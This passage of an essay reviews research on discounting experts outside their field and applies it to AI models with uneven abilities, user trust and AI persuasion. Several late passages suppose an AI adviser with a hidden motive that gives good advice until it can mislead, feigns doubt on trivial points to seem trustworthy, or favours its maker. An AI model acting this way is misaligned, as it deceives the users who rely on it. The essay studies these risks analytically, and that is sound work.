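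The number of signatures would be weak evidence even if the signatories were in the right field. Roughly ten million Americans hold degrees that would qualify them to sign, so if 99% of them thought the petition was wrong, that would still leave 100,000 potential signatories. The organizers could seek out supporters, just as a party in court can choose which expert to call, so we would also need to know how many people disagreed.

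The petition can still be persuasive. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) surveyed Americans about several misleading claims and found the petition's claim the most convincing. They then asked more than 2,000 people to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, before and after showing them different messages.

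People who read that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points, while those who saw only the petition lowered theirs by about 9. Among people who read the 97% figure and then saw the petition, estimates hardly changed, so the signatures of engineers and doctors had cancelled the effect of an accurate statement about the relevant specialists.

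The researchers also tested whether warning people beforehand, which psychologists call inoculation, could prevent the petition from having this effect. Some participants read the 97% figure with a general warning that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided. After seeing the petition, they still raised their estimates by about 6 points. Others also read specific criticisms of the petition, and their estimates rose by about 13 points. The detailed warning preserved about two thirds of the accurate message's effect.

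One of these criticisms was that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science. But the warning also included the criticisms that some signatures were fake, such as Charles Darwin's and those of members of the Spice Girls, and that the signatories were a tiny fraction of American science graduates. Fake signatures would make readers suspicious whatever the signatories' fields, so the experiment can't show how much people discounted the petition because its signatories lacked relevant expertise.

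Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested a warning that was more clearly about expertise. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* includes an experiment with almost 400 Americans, some of whom read about the tactic of using "fake experts", people who look like authorities but lack the relevant expertise. The warning used the example of an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of doctors. It didn't mention the petition, so readers had to make the connection themselves.

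Without the warning, the petition made strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept that humans are warming the planet, and made people less keen on free markets more likely to accept it. The warning largely removed this polarizing effect. Free-market supporters are the most likely to want the petition to be right, so this is better evidence than most that people can learn to discount an authority who tells them what they want to hear.

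Both teams tested their warnings only on a misleading petition, so the warnings could have worked just by making people distrust any long list of scientists. In 2020, 239 scientists, many from outside medicine, signed an appeal to recognize that COVID-19 spreads through the air, and they were right. To show that a warning improves people's judgment rather than just making them more suspicious, researchers would need to show some participants a misleading petition and others a sound one, and check that those who see the sound one still believe it.

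### Eminence in the wrong field

None of these experiments tested an expert as eminent as Linus Pauling. Van Antwerpen's critics were professors, but the researchers deliberately kept their seniority the same. The engineer in the abortion study had written a bestseller, but he wasn't a distinguished engineer. We therefore don't know how much, if at all, an audience discounts a Nobel laureate who speaks outside his field.

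Güngör and colleagues' second study comes closest to testing whether audiences discount out-of-field experts, because its biographies varied qualifications and recognition separately. A relevant degree increased trust by 0.53 standard deviations. Recognition from other scientists, an Ivy League degree and a public following together increased it by 0.61. If these effects add up, people would trust an expert with all three but no relevant degree slightly more than an expert with only a relevant degree.

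This calculation probably isn't a good guide to Pauling. The recognition in the biographies was for work on the subject in question, which is a good reason to trust someone. Pauling's prizes were for work on other subjects, so people might give them less weight. But a Nobel Prize is far more impressive than an invented researcher's citations and awards.

Eminence might also make the mismatch harder to notice. People in these studies let one good quality improve their impression of a person's other qualities, and they thought a degree was more relevant when its holder agreed with them. A famous chemist's training may similarly seem more relevant to medicine than an unknown chemist's. Güngör and colleagues suggest that laypeople might consider a chemist like Pauling "close enough" to medicine but would reject an engineer.

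A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could attribute the claim that vitamin C shortens colds to a Nobel laureate in chemistry, an ordinary chemist, a laureate in medicine or an ordinary doctor who runs clinical trials. They would need to ask people how likely the claim was before and after hearing it, because people may call a speaker unqualified and still believe him. If the laureate in chemistry changed people's minds more than the ordinary doctor did, the prize would have influenced them more than the speaker's field did.

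Even then, we would know how much people discounted the chemist, but not whether that was the right amount. Of the experiments described here, we can judge this only for the one with the shapes, because Marks and colleagues decided in advance how accurate each source would be. Researchers could do the same with real experts by using claims that specialists have since settled, some true and some false. They could then compare how far people trusted each speaker with how often speakers of that kind had been right.

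## AI models with uneven abilities

People in those experiments knew each expert's field because researchers had told them. A chatbot has no degree or career to compare with a question, and it answers questions about heart medication and house prices in the same fluent prose. A user may still need to trust one answer more than the other, because AI models are much better at some things than at others.

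### Whether a model can trespass

Ballantyne's definition of an expert requires only evidence and skill, not a degree, so a model could have a home field made up of the questions it answers reliably.

Nobody can name the field in which an AI model is reliable. Cardiology has a name, a training programme and a licensing body, and its questions are mostly about hearts. But the questions a model answers reliably may be scattered across every subject, with failures in between that no human specialist would make. This is a jagged capability profile, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that follows neither the divisions between human fields nor human ideas of difficulty.

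An AI model comes closest to trespassing when it confidently answers a question on which it is less reliable than it sounds. As with a trespassing expert, the danger is that people will trust the answer because the model was reliable on other questions.

A model rarely lacks evidence the way the cardiologist does when she talks about housing. Its training text includes published work from most fields, and many models can search for more. But it may lack details of the case it is asked about, or things specialists never write down, such as their private doubts about a questionnaire. A model can also have the evidence but lack the skill to use it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "Potemkin understanding", in which models pass tests of a concept and then fail to apply it.

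The comparison with trespassing is inexact because a model can be overconfident on a subject it usually gets right, which in a human expert would be carelessness. The comparison is closer if limited to questions for which the model lacks the evidence or the skill, though outsiders often find it hard to tell those cases from ordinary mistakes.

It is also unclear whether a model can have a duty to lower its confidence, as Ballantyne thinks experts do. The practical question is whether its stated confidence falls when its accuracy does. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, whether or not their answers were right. They conclude that human experts "typically know the boundaries of their competence" in a way current models don't. The study is old for this technology, and the conclusion seems to overrate human experts, given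 how overconfident Tetlock's forecasters were.

In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) suggests why experts might stay confident when they move to an unfamiliar problem. In what Mars calls transitive expert error, an expert applies reasoning that works in his own field to a problem that looks similar but has different causes. Recognizing a familiar pattern feels as easy as usual, so he doesn't sense that he is out of his depth. Michael Levitt might have made this error when he used a smooth curve to forecast an epidemic that people were actively slowing.

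Mars extends the idea to AI systems that route each input to one of several specialized components. The router may pick the wrong component because a question resembles those that component handles, or there may be no suitable component. The output can sound equally confident in both cases. Engineers can at least record which component the router chose, or run several and look for disagreement, which they can't do with a human expert's thinking.

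Mars presents no new data to support this hypothesis, which predicts that experts will do worse than novices on problems that look familiar but work differently. Wineburg's historians and Tetlock's forecasters both beat students on questions outside their specialties. Neither study set out to use problems of this kind, so they don't refute the prediction, but they do suggest that expertise usually helps somewhat in neighboring areas.

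### How uneven current models are

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. Since then, examples of AI weaknesses have gone out of date quickly. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues were still using ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, to show where humans have the advantage. Leading models scored under 5% on the puzzles when they came out in 2025 and now score above 90%.

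Other results that Margondai and colleagues collect still show large differences. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit for human contestants, a result officially certified as gold-medal standard. But robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Because these are different machines, the contrast shows that AI as a whole is uneven but does not show that any one model is.

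Some gaps have narrowed quickly. When GAIA, a set of questions that people find simple, came out in 2023, humans scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%. Agent frameworks, which let a model use tools and work through a task in steps, have since done much better. A user therefore can't assume that a weakness she has read about still applies to the system she is using.

AI systems can also be uneven within a single test. On RE-Bench, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when the time limit was two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when it was 32 hours. Someone who judged those agents by their short tasks would have trusted them too much on long ones. Those figures were published in 2025, and agents can now handle longer tasks, so humans probably need more time to outscore them than they did then.

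### Two models with the same average

An average score can hide whether a model's errors are easy to avoid. Suppose model A is always right in nine topics and always wrong in the tenth, while model B is right 90% of the time in every topic. Both average 90%. A user asks each model 100 questions on each topic and ignores its answers on any topic where she knows it is weak.

| | Model A | Model B |
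|---|---|---|
| Right answers she uses without discounting | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong answers she uses without discounting | 100 | 100 |
| Right answers she uses when ignoring weak topics | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong answers she uses when ignoring weak topics | 0 | 100 |

Discounting by topic removes all of A's errors but none of B's, because B has no weak topic. If she dropped one of B's topics, she would lose 90 right answers along with 10 wrong ones, and B's remaining answers would be no more accurate.

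To benefit fully from A's pattern, she has to know which topic is the weak one. If she picks the wrong topic, she discards 100 right answers and keeps every error. Even if she recognizes and ignores only 80% of the answers in the weak topic, and mistakenly ignores 5% of the others, she uses 855 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so about 98% of the answers she relies on are right. Her accuracy improves as long as she ignores a larger share of the answers in the weak topic than of the rest.

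A model with a lower average can be the better choice. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a less capable system with systematic failures is much easier to put to use than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. For example, a third model might always be right in eight topics and always wrong in two, averaging 80%. A user who ignores its answers on the two weak topics gets 800 right answers and no wrong ones, compared with 900 right and 100 wrong from B.

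She should choose the 80% model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, and B otherwise. She also has to find someone else to answer the 200 questions she no longer asks, which may be easy in a hospital but impossible for someone at home.

### What people infer from one answer

Users don't get a list of a model's weak topics, so they have to guess from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define the human generalization function as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, after seeing how it answered another.

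Researchers asked people how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests, and the survey produced 18,972 examples. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the other answer didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it seemed likely to.

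People revised their estimates fairly predictably. A small language model trained on the survey ranked a pair of questions that changed someone's belief above a pair that didn't about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). If a model fails an easy question, people doubt it on hard ones, but they infer little about the hard ones from a correct answer to an easy one, which is a sensible way to judge a person.

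Predicting how a model would do on one question from its answer to another worked badly for the models of the time. Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly answered a question about how much of their extra income people spend, then got basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in one football problem but failed on another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would also get the second question right.

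Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a better model could do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user would give the first model only arithmetic problems. But if she sees the second solve a multivariable problem, she may assume it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

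Suppose she has 100 questions of each type. The first model answers 100 questions, all correctly. The second answers 300 and gets 200 right, so its accuracy in use is only 67%. In symbols,

accuracy in use = Σ h(x) t(x)

where h(x) is the share of her questions that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In an exam, h is the same for every model, so the second model can't score lower than the first. In ordinary use, h depends on what she believes about each model.

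The second model still gives her 100 more right answers than the first, along with 100 wrong ones. It is worse for her only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model gets right everything that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of use would make the weaker model more accurate than the stronger one. The proof does not show that people actually use models that way.

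Their test of eight real models gave some support to the worry. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's performance. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, came first when users relied on any model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but last when they required 99%, because users' confidence in a wrong answer then counted far more heavily against it.

But the gap between first and last at 99% was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. They also used the small model's predictions of people's beliefs instead of watching people use GPT-4. All eight models are now old, and people may have learned to generalize differently since. The study's lasting contribution is the idea that a model's usefulness depends partly on whether people can guess where it will fail.

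### Gaps in a bridge

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out some consequences of uneven reliability mathematically. He imagines all possible tasks laid out along a line, with points scattered along it where the AI has the right answer. Between two points it has to estimate, and its expected error is largest in the middle of the gap. For a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is

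error = d(X − d) / X

which averages X/6 over the whole gap.

Gans compares an AI model's uneven abilities to a bridge whose planks sag between the supports. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who accepts an average of no more than 6 metres would cross if she read the 5-metre average in the engineer's report, then regret it once she was on the bridge.

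A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. If the points fall at random, the gap around such a task is, on average, twice as wide as the average gap. A test that samples every gap equally will then make the AI look twice as reliable as users find it.

Doubling the number of supports on this bridge cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The planks sag less everywhere, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans. Gans uses this example to explain why models can improve on every test while their failures remain surprising.

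The benefit of another support depends on where the developer puts it. In the middle of an 8-metre span, it reduces the average length of the span a walker is standing on from 6.8 metres to 3.6, but in the middle of a 2-metre span, it reduces that average only to 6.6. Either placement gives the same simple average, about 3.3 metres, so a developer trying to improve that number has no reason to fix the worst gap first.

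These results assume that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. But people ask many questions about popular subjects, which also have the most training text. If most questions fall within the short spans, users will have a better experience than Gans predicts. He recognizes that a test made up of questions people really ask would also avoid the problem.

Gans's model also shows how much a user could gain from discounting if she could see where the AI is unreliable. If relying on the AI for everything were exactly as good for her as not using it at all, using it only on tasks where its expected error was low enough would give her about a third of the benefit of a flawless system. She gains much less from being selective once the AI is reliable enough to use for almost everything.

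Users have to find the gaps through experience, which is slow when their tasks vary. Someone who uses a model for one kind of contract can soon learn where it fails, but someone who asks it about everything may never do so. Caution makes this worse, because a user who stops asking about a subject after a few bad answers won't notice when a new version gets it right. Gans shows that she gains nothing from such improvements until she tries again or sees better results on similar tasks. It can be sensible to discount a cardiologist's views on housing throughout her career, but a user who learned in 2025 that models fail at unfamiliar puzzles, and still believes it, would already be discounting them too much.

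Gans offers a theory but no measurements, so his paper can't show how uneven any real model's abilities are. It also leaves open how people react when they see a model fail.

### Errors on easy tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

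Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. People therefore did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at easy things seems harder to predict. But people who saw it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, against 25 for those who saw it fail on complex ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

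The number of errors didn't have much effect either. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration would value the chance at 45, 35 or 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents from the best record to the worst, but the bids dropped by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which gave them a reason to bid less, but this doesn't fully explain why the record made so little difference.

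Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, slightly more than errors on complex ones. Similarly, Van Antwerpen's participants rated a critic lower for being in the wrong field but changed their view of the claim much less. In both studies, people's stated opinions of the source changed more than their use of it.

These average bids can't show whether people discounted the tool only where it was weak. A participant who had seen it fail only on complex diagrams should have bid high for simple ones and low for complex ones, but someone who ignored that pattern and bid the same amount for every diagram could have had the same average. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare each person's bids on the two kinds of diagram.

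Anthis and colleagues think alignment and clarity affect how people respond to uneven abilities. Alignment is how well the tool's strengths match what users expect, and clarity is how sure users are of where those strengths lie. A calculator works very differently from a human mathematician, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does. In their experiment, the errors were all at one end of the scale, so both patterns were fairly easy to spot. They suggest that errors would deter people more if they were scattered at random or linked to something obscure, such as an unusual character in a label.

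### Profiles of what a model can do

Users could also get help from someone who has measured a model's strengths. Prunty and colleagues compare this to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres. That is a better guide to her next jump than an 85% success rate, because the percentage leaves out the height of the bar.

The researchers began with 18 mental abilities, such as working memory and spatial reasoning, and had two AI models rate about 19,500 test questions on how much of each ability they required. The models' ratings didn't agree for two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped those and sorted the rest into eight groups. They then estimated each system's level in all eight from the questions it got right and wrong.

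The six systems tested, from Google and OpenAI, had much the same strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest on planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects. Google's two Gemini 3 models did better than the others mainly on planning and combining information. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the ability levels are probably out of date.

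The peaks and troughs also aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers defined the levels of demand separately for each ability. A very demanding question about memory isn't necessarily as hard as a very demanding one about social understanding. The systems' raw accuracy varied less, from 46% on questions that required keeping track of objects to 65% on those that required social understanding.

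To match systems with jobs, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which activities mattered most in their work and which abilities those activities required. They combined the answers with the profiles to score each system's suitability for each activity. People can use these scores to decide what to try first, but the scores aren't probabilities of success, and a system could score well while falling short on something essential. The researchers checked their method on simulated systems whose abilities they already knew, but they haven't yet shown that it predicts performance in real workplaces.

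Profiles of this kind could still change what users discount. Suppose a model fails only on questions that require keeping track of where objects are, and these make up a tenth of the questions in every subject, from surgery to warehouse planning. A user who sorts her questions by subject will find that the model is right about 90% of the time in each one, like B. If she sorts them by the ability they require, the model will look like A, with one weakness she can avoid.

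It is harder to tell whether a question suits an AI model's abilities than whether it falls within an expert's field. A cardiologist's patient knows at once that house prices are outside cardiology. Someone using a profile of a model's abilities has to work out which abilities a question requires, and may not know that until someone has answered it correctly.

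## Whether discounting works on an adviser competent in most fields

Developers keep closing the gaps in their models' abilities, so it is worth asking what would happen if very few gaps were left. People might hand most of their questions to one delegate, a person or system that they let judge or decide for them. The patient who ignores his cardiologist's housing forecast would have no similar reason to ignore the delegate's. This suggests an argument that the delegate would have more influence than any human expert:

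1. Audiences limit an expert's influence partly by noticing where her field ends and giving her less weight beyond it.
2. They can do this only if they can see the edge of her field and she is less reliable outside it.
3. A delegate that is competent in nearly every field has no such edge.
4. So discounting by field puts no limit on its influence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it concerns only one kind of limit. People might still resist the delegate because they distrust machines, prefer their own judgment or hear a specialist disagree.

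### The four conditions

Discounting experts who spoke outside their field seemed to work only when audiences could see where the field ended, the experts were in fact less reliable beyond it, specialists answered them in public, and the audience had no strong wish to believe the claim.

AI models have no visible boundary to their expertise. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) argues that models express memory, inference and speculation with the same fluency, so everything they write looks equally certain.

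Today's models have uneven abilities, but for the delegate in the argument, there is no drop in reliability to notice.

Specialists rarely reply in public to a chatbot's answers because it gives them to one person in private, where specialists who would object never see them. This has little to do with the chatbot's competence. Kelvin and Pauling published their claims, so specialists could read them and object. Specialists can test a model and publish the results, but these tests cover only a small sample of what it tells people.

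Wishful listeners are a problem with any adviser, but a delegate that talks to people one at a time could make it worse because it can tell each of them something different. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that an AI adviser had about two and a half times the odds of persuading someone when its first message flattered them. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so flattery may not have caused the difference.

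### If the delegate is usually right

If the adviser is reliable in every field, discounting its claims would be a mistake. Someone who gave its views on housing as little weight as his cardiologist's views on housing would miss good advice.

If people stopped discounting an adviser who is competent in most fields, they would lose a limit on the adviser's influence, though not a protection against incompetence. A biased cardiologist can do damage mainly in cardiology, because her patients listen less closely when she turns to other subjects, but a biased adviser trusted in most fields could mislead the same people about medicine, investments and politics.

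Honest errors would also spread further if everyone consulted the same adviser. If a thousand advisers each get one question in ten wrong, independently of each other, about 900 of them will be right on any given question. A single adviser with the same accuracy would give everyone the wrong answer on one question in ten.

The argument also assumes that discounting by field used to work, and often it didn't. Geologists gave Kelvin too much weight, people trusted an engineer on abortion when he agreed with them, and Levy doubts that laypeople can tell when experts are speaking outside their field. Audiences lose little if they can no longer use a check they rarely used. But the check probably worked best in obvious cases, such as a cardiologist talking about house prices, and those cases disappear when people take every question to the same adviser.

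Some questions have no agreed experts, such as how many months of schooling a country should give up to prevent a thousand deaths. An audience can't discount anyone's answer to such a question for coming from outside the relevant field. An adviser's competence in most fields doesn't change this, but people who have found the adviser reliable on questions with checkable answers may trust it too much on questions without them.

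Hybridized questions, which draw on several fields, are a better reason to welcome a broad adviser. An epidemiologist asked whether to close schools in a pandemic is an outsider to the economics and the research on education. An adviser competent in all three fields might be the only one qualified to answer, and a listener who preferred the epidemiologist because she has a recognized specialty would be trusting someone who is speaking outside her field. The listener would still need some evidence that the broad adviser can combine the parts sensibly, which is harder to test than its knowledge of each field.

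### Doubting the adviser's motives

A listener can doubt that an adviser knows the answer or that she wants to share it. Competence in most fields removes much of the doubt about her knowledge but doesn't address her motives, so perhaps audiences could limit a delegate's influence by asking whose interests the delegate serves.

A listener should respond differently to doubts about an adviser's motives than to doubts about her knowledge. He should ignore her if she is only guessing, but if she is trying to mislead him and there are only two possible answers, he should lean towards the one she argues against.

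Jones and colleagues tested whether people can tell these advisers apart. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students saw the correct answer after each one.

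The fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about. Even when the model had been wrong on all four earlier questions, it persuaded students 61% of the time. They realized that it was unreliable but didn't know why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the explanation that it had made errors 5.7, and the explanation that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers, as the researchers in fact had, 5.9.

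A later experiment with 420 students made persuasion harder. The last question was now one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Only some students saw the correct answers along the way. The table shows how often the model talked students out of a correct answer in conversation.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students saw the correct answers | Students didn't see them |
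|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who saw the answers learned to resist a model that was always wrong. The model's record made no reliable difference to students who didn't see the answers and so had no way to learn it. Students who had watched the model be right four times were the easiest to mislead. A capable adviser with a hidden motive could exploit this by giving good advice until it had a reason to give bad advice.

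An adviser's overall record might not reveal a bias towards its maker. Suppose an adviser answers 1,000 questions and gets 990 right, and all ten wrong answers favour its maker's products. An honest adviser that makes ten random mistakes would have the same score. To tell them apart, someone would have to look specifically at the questions on which the maker has something to gain.

Audiences already respond weakly to vested interests, even when researchers describe the interests to them. An AI model's vested interests are harder to see. A patient may be able to find out that a drug company pays his doctor, but he may have no way to discover whether a chatbot is biased by its maker's aims, hidden instructions or an accident of training.

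### AI against skilled persuaders

Broad knowledge can also make an adviser more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with unusually persuasive people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

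The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which policies everyone would argue about, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

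| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

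The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

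Few humans have dozens of facts ready on each of ten subjects. The AI led the debaters on all ten, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, even on policies the debaters had chosen. But the debaters were experts in arguing rather than in the policies, and the experiments didn't test an economist on economic policy. Participants also weren't told whether their partner was an AI, so they had no clear chance to discount it for being one.

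The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted people again, usually about ten months later. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. A delegate that people consult every day would have many more chances to influence them, but these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

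Knowing that an adviser is an AI may not make people discount its advice much. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people advised by an AI recognized it as one. It still won agreement in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. The human advisers were ordinary participants, many of whom knew little about the questions, so this result doesn't show that people would prefer an AI to a specialist.

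### When the AI and a specialist disagree

In surveys, people prefer the specialist to an AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 people what they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor working alone, and only 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis reviewed by a doctor. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consent to surgery, participants preferred a human doctor with worse information to an AI with better information. If they wanted accurate information from the conversation, they discounted the AI too heavily.

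People may behave differently when they face a specific disagreement. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 Americans to imagine they had been scanned for lung cancer. When a radiologist alone advised another scan in six months, 63% chose to wait, but only 47.9% did when an AI tool recommended immediate further testing and the radiologist still advised waiting.

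The AI therefore turned about 15 in 100 people against the radiologist's advice. They may have been choosing caution more than siding with the AI, since people who generally want more medical treatment were the least willing to accept the advice to wait.

For other participants, the radiologist recommended immediate testing and the AI advised that waiting was fine. Of these, 64.5% followed the radiologist. The AI may still have dissuaded some people from immediate testing, but we can't tell how many, because no group had a radiologist recommend it without an AI also giving advice.

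The AI in this experiment was also a specialized tool used in the radiologist's own field. To test the argument about broad advisers, researchers would have to let a general-purpose AI disagree with specialists in several fields and see whether people discounted its advice more in some fields than in others.

Evidence from healthcare suggests that a chatbot may affect patients' stated intentions more than their behavior. According to *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to one reported less intention to comply with their physicians' recommendations than other patients did, but followed them about as often.

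People also hold on to their first judgment. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts and then revised them after receiving advice. When two AI systems advised them, they gave their original estimate about a third of the weight, so someone who started at 60 and heard 90 from both would end up at about 80. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people put weight on their own assessments even though the AI is often more accurate.

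The influence of an adviser competent in most fields has limits, but they are much cruder than discounting by field. Someone who always gives his own guess a third of the weight resists good advice as much as bad, and someone who distrusts all AI ignores it even on the subjects where it is best.

### How much weight AI testimony deserves

Lange (2025) asks in *Epistemic Deference to AI* what a rational user should do when an AI system is more reliable than the user. One answer is that the system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons completely, because mixing in his own opinion can only make him less accurate.

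Lange rejects this answer. The system may not have considered everything the user knows, and it shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human authority is failing. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has nothing left to check it against. Lange thinks the user should instead weigh the AI's output as one reason among others.

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 20% chance that a drug is safe for him, and an AI's assertion that it is safe raises his estimate to 67%. He also remembers a bad reaction to a similar drug, which is four times as likely if the AI's claim is false as if it is true. If the AI had no information about the reaction, he should combine the two pieces of evidence and lower his estimate to about 33%. If he had already told the AI about the reaction and its answer took that into account, he would be wrong to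 count the reaction again.

Lange's rule is to defer to a system with proven reliability unless one of four things is true:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons of his own that the system probably didn't consider.

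Checking for a validated domain is another form of discounting by field, and it works only if someone has defined the domain. This is possible for a tool that reads lung scans, and Lange thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close to deserving deference. A general chatbot has no such boundary for users to check, which may be why the drafters of proposed Rule 707 wanted judges to ask whether anyone had tested a system in similar circumstances. Of Lange's exceptions, the user's own reasons are probably the most practical for a layperson, who often knows things about his situation that he hasn't told anyone.

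Lange's rule is closer to complete deference than it first appears, because a user who notices none of the four exceptions defers. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often failed to notice recurring errors unless someone showed them the answers. But Lange limits this risk by setting a high standard for deference, which he thinks few current AI systems meet.

### Accuracy records

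An accuracy record for each subject would partly replace the missing boundary. The experiments with students showed that people can use such a record if they see the results promptly. But someone who asks for advice about a career or a diet may wait years for the result, and even then he won't know how much the advice affected it.

On some questions, even specialists can't agree on the result. Levy gives the example of deaths caused by the 2008 recession. One study estimated at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another estimated more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. Other research finds that the overall death rate tends to fall in a recession. Nobody could fairly score an adviser's forecast of the recession's effect on health until this is resolved.

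*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that a test that counts only correct answers can give the same score to a model that invents answers and one that admits it doesn't know. The model that admits ignorance is much safer to use, so a good record would count wrong answers and refusals separately.

Users would also have to trust whoever keeps the record. Levy raises this problem about appraisals of human experts, since a layperson who can't choose between experts may be no better at choosing between the people who rate them.

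### Stated uncertainty

A model could mark its limits by flagging answers it is unsure of, much as English courts require expert witnesses to say when a question falls outside their expertise. The model would do this question by question, so nobody would need to define where a field ends. This requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy, though. A model with a hidden motive could also admit doubt about unimportant things to seem trustworthy on the rest.

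*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) considers whether, when an AI declines some questions, people who see themselves as experts become more willing to accept its other advice and people who don't become less willing. If so, a model that admitted its limits would lose influence over the users who depend on it most.

### Specialists who reply

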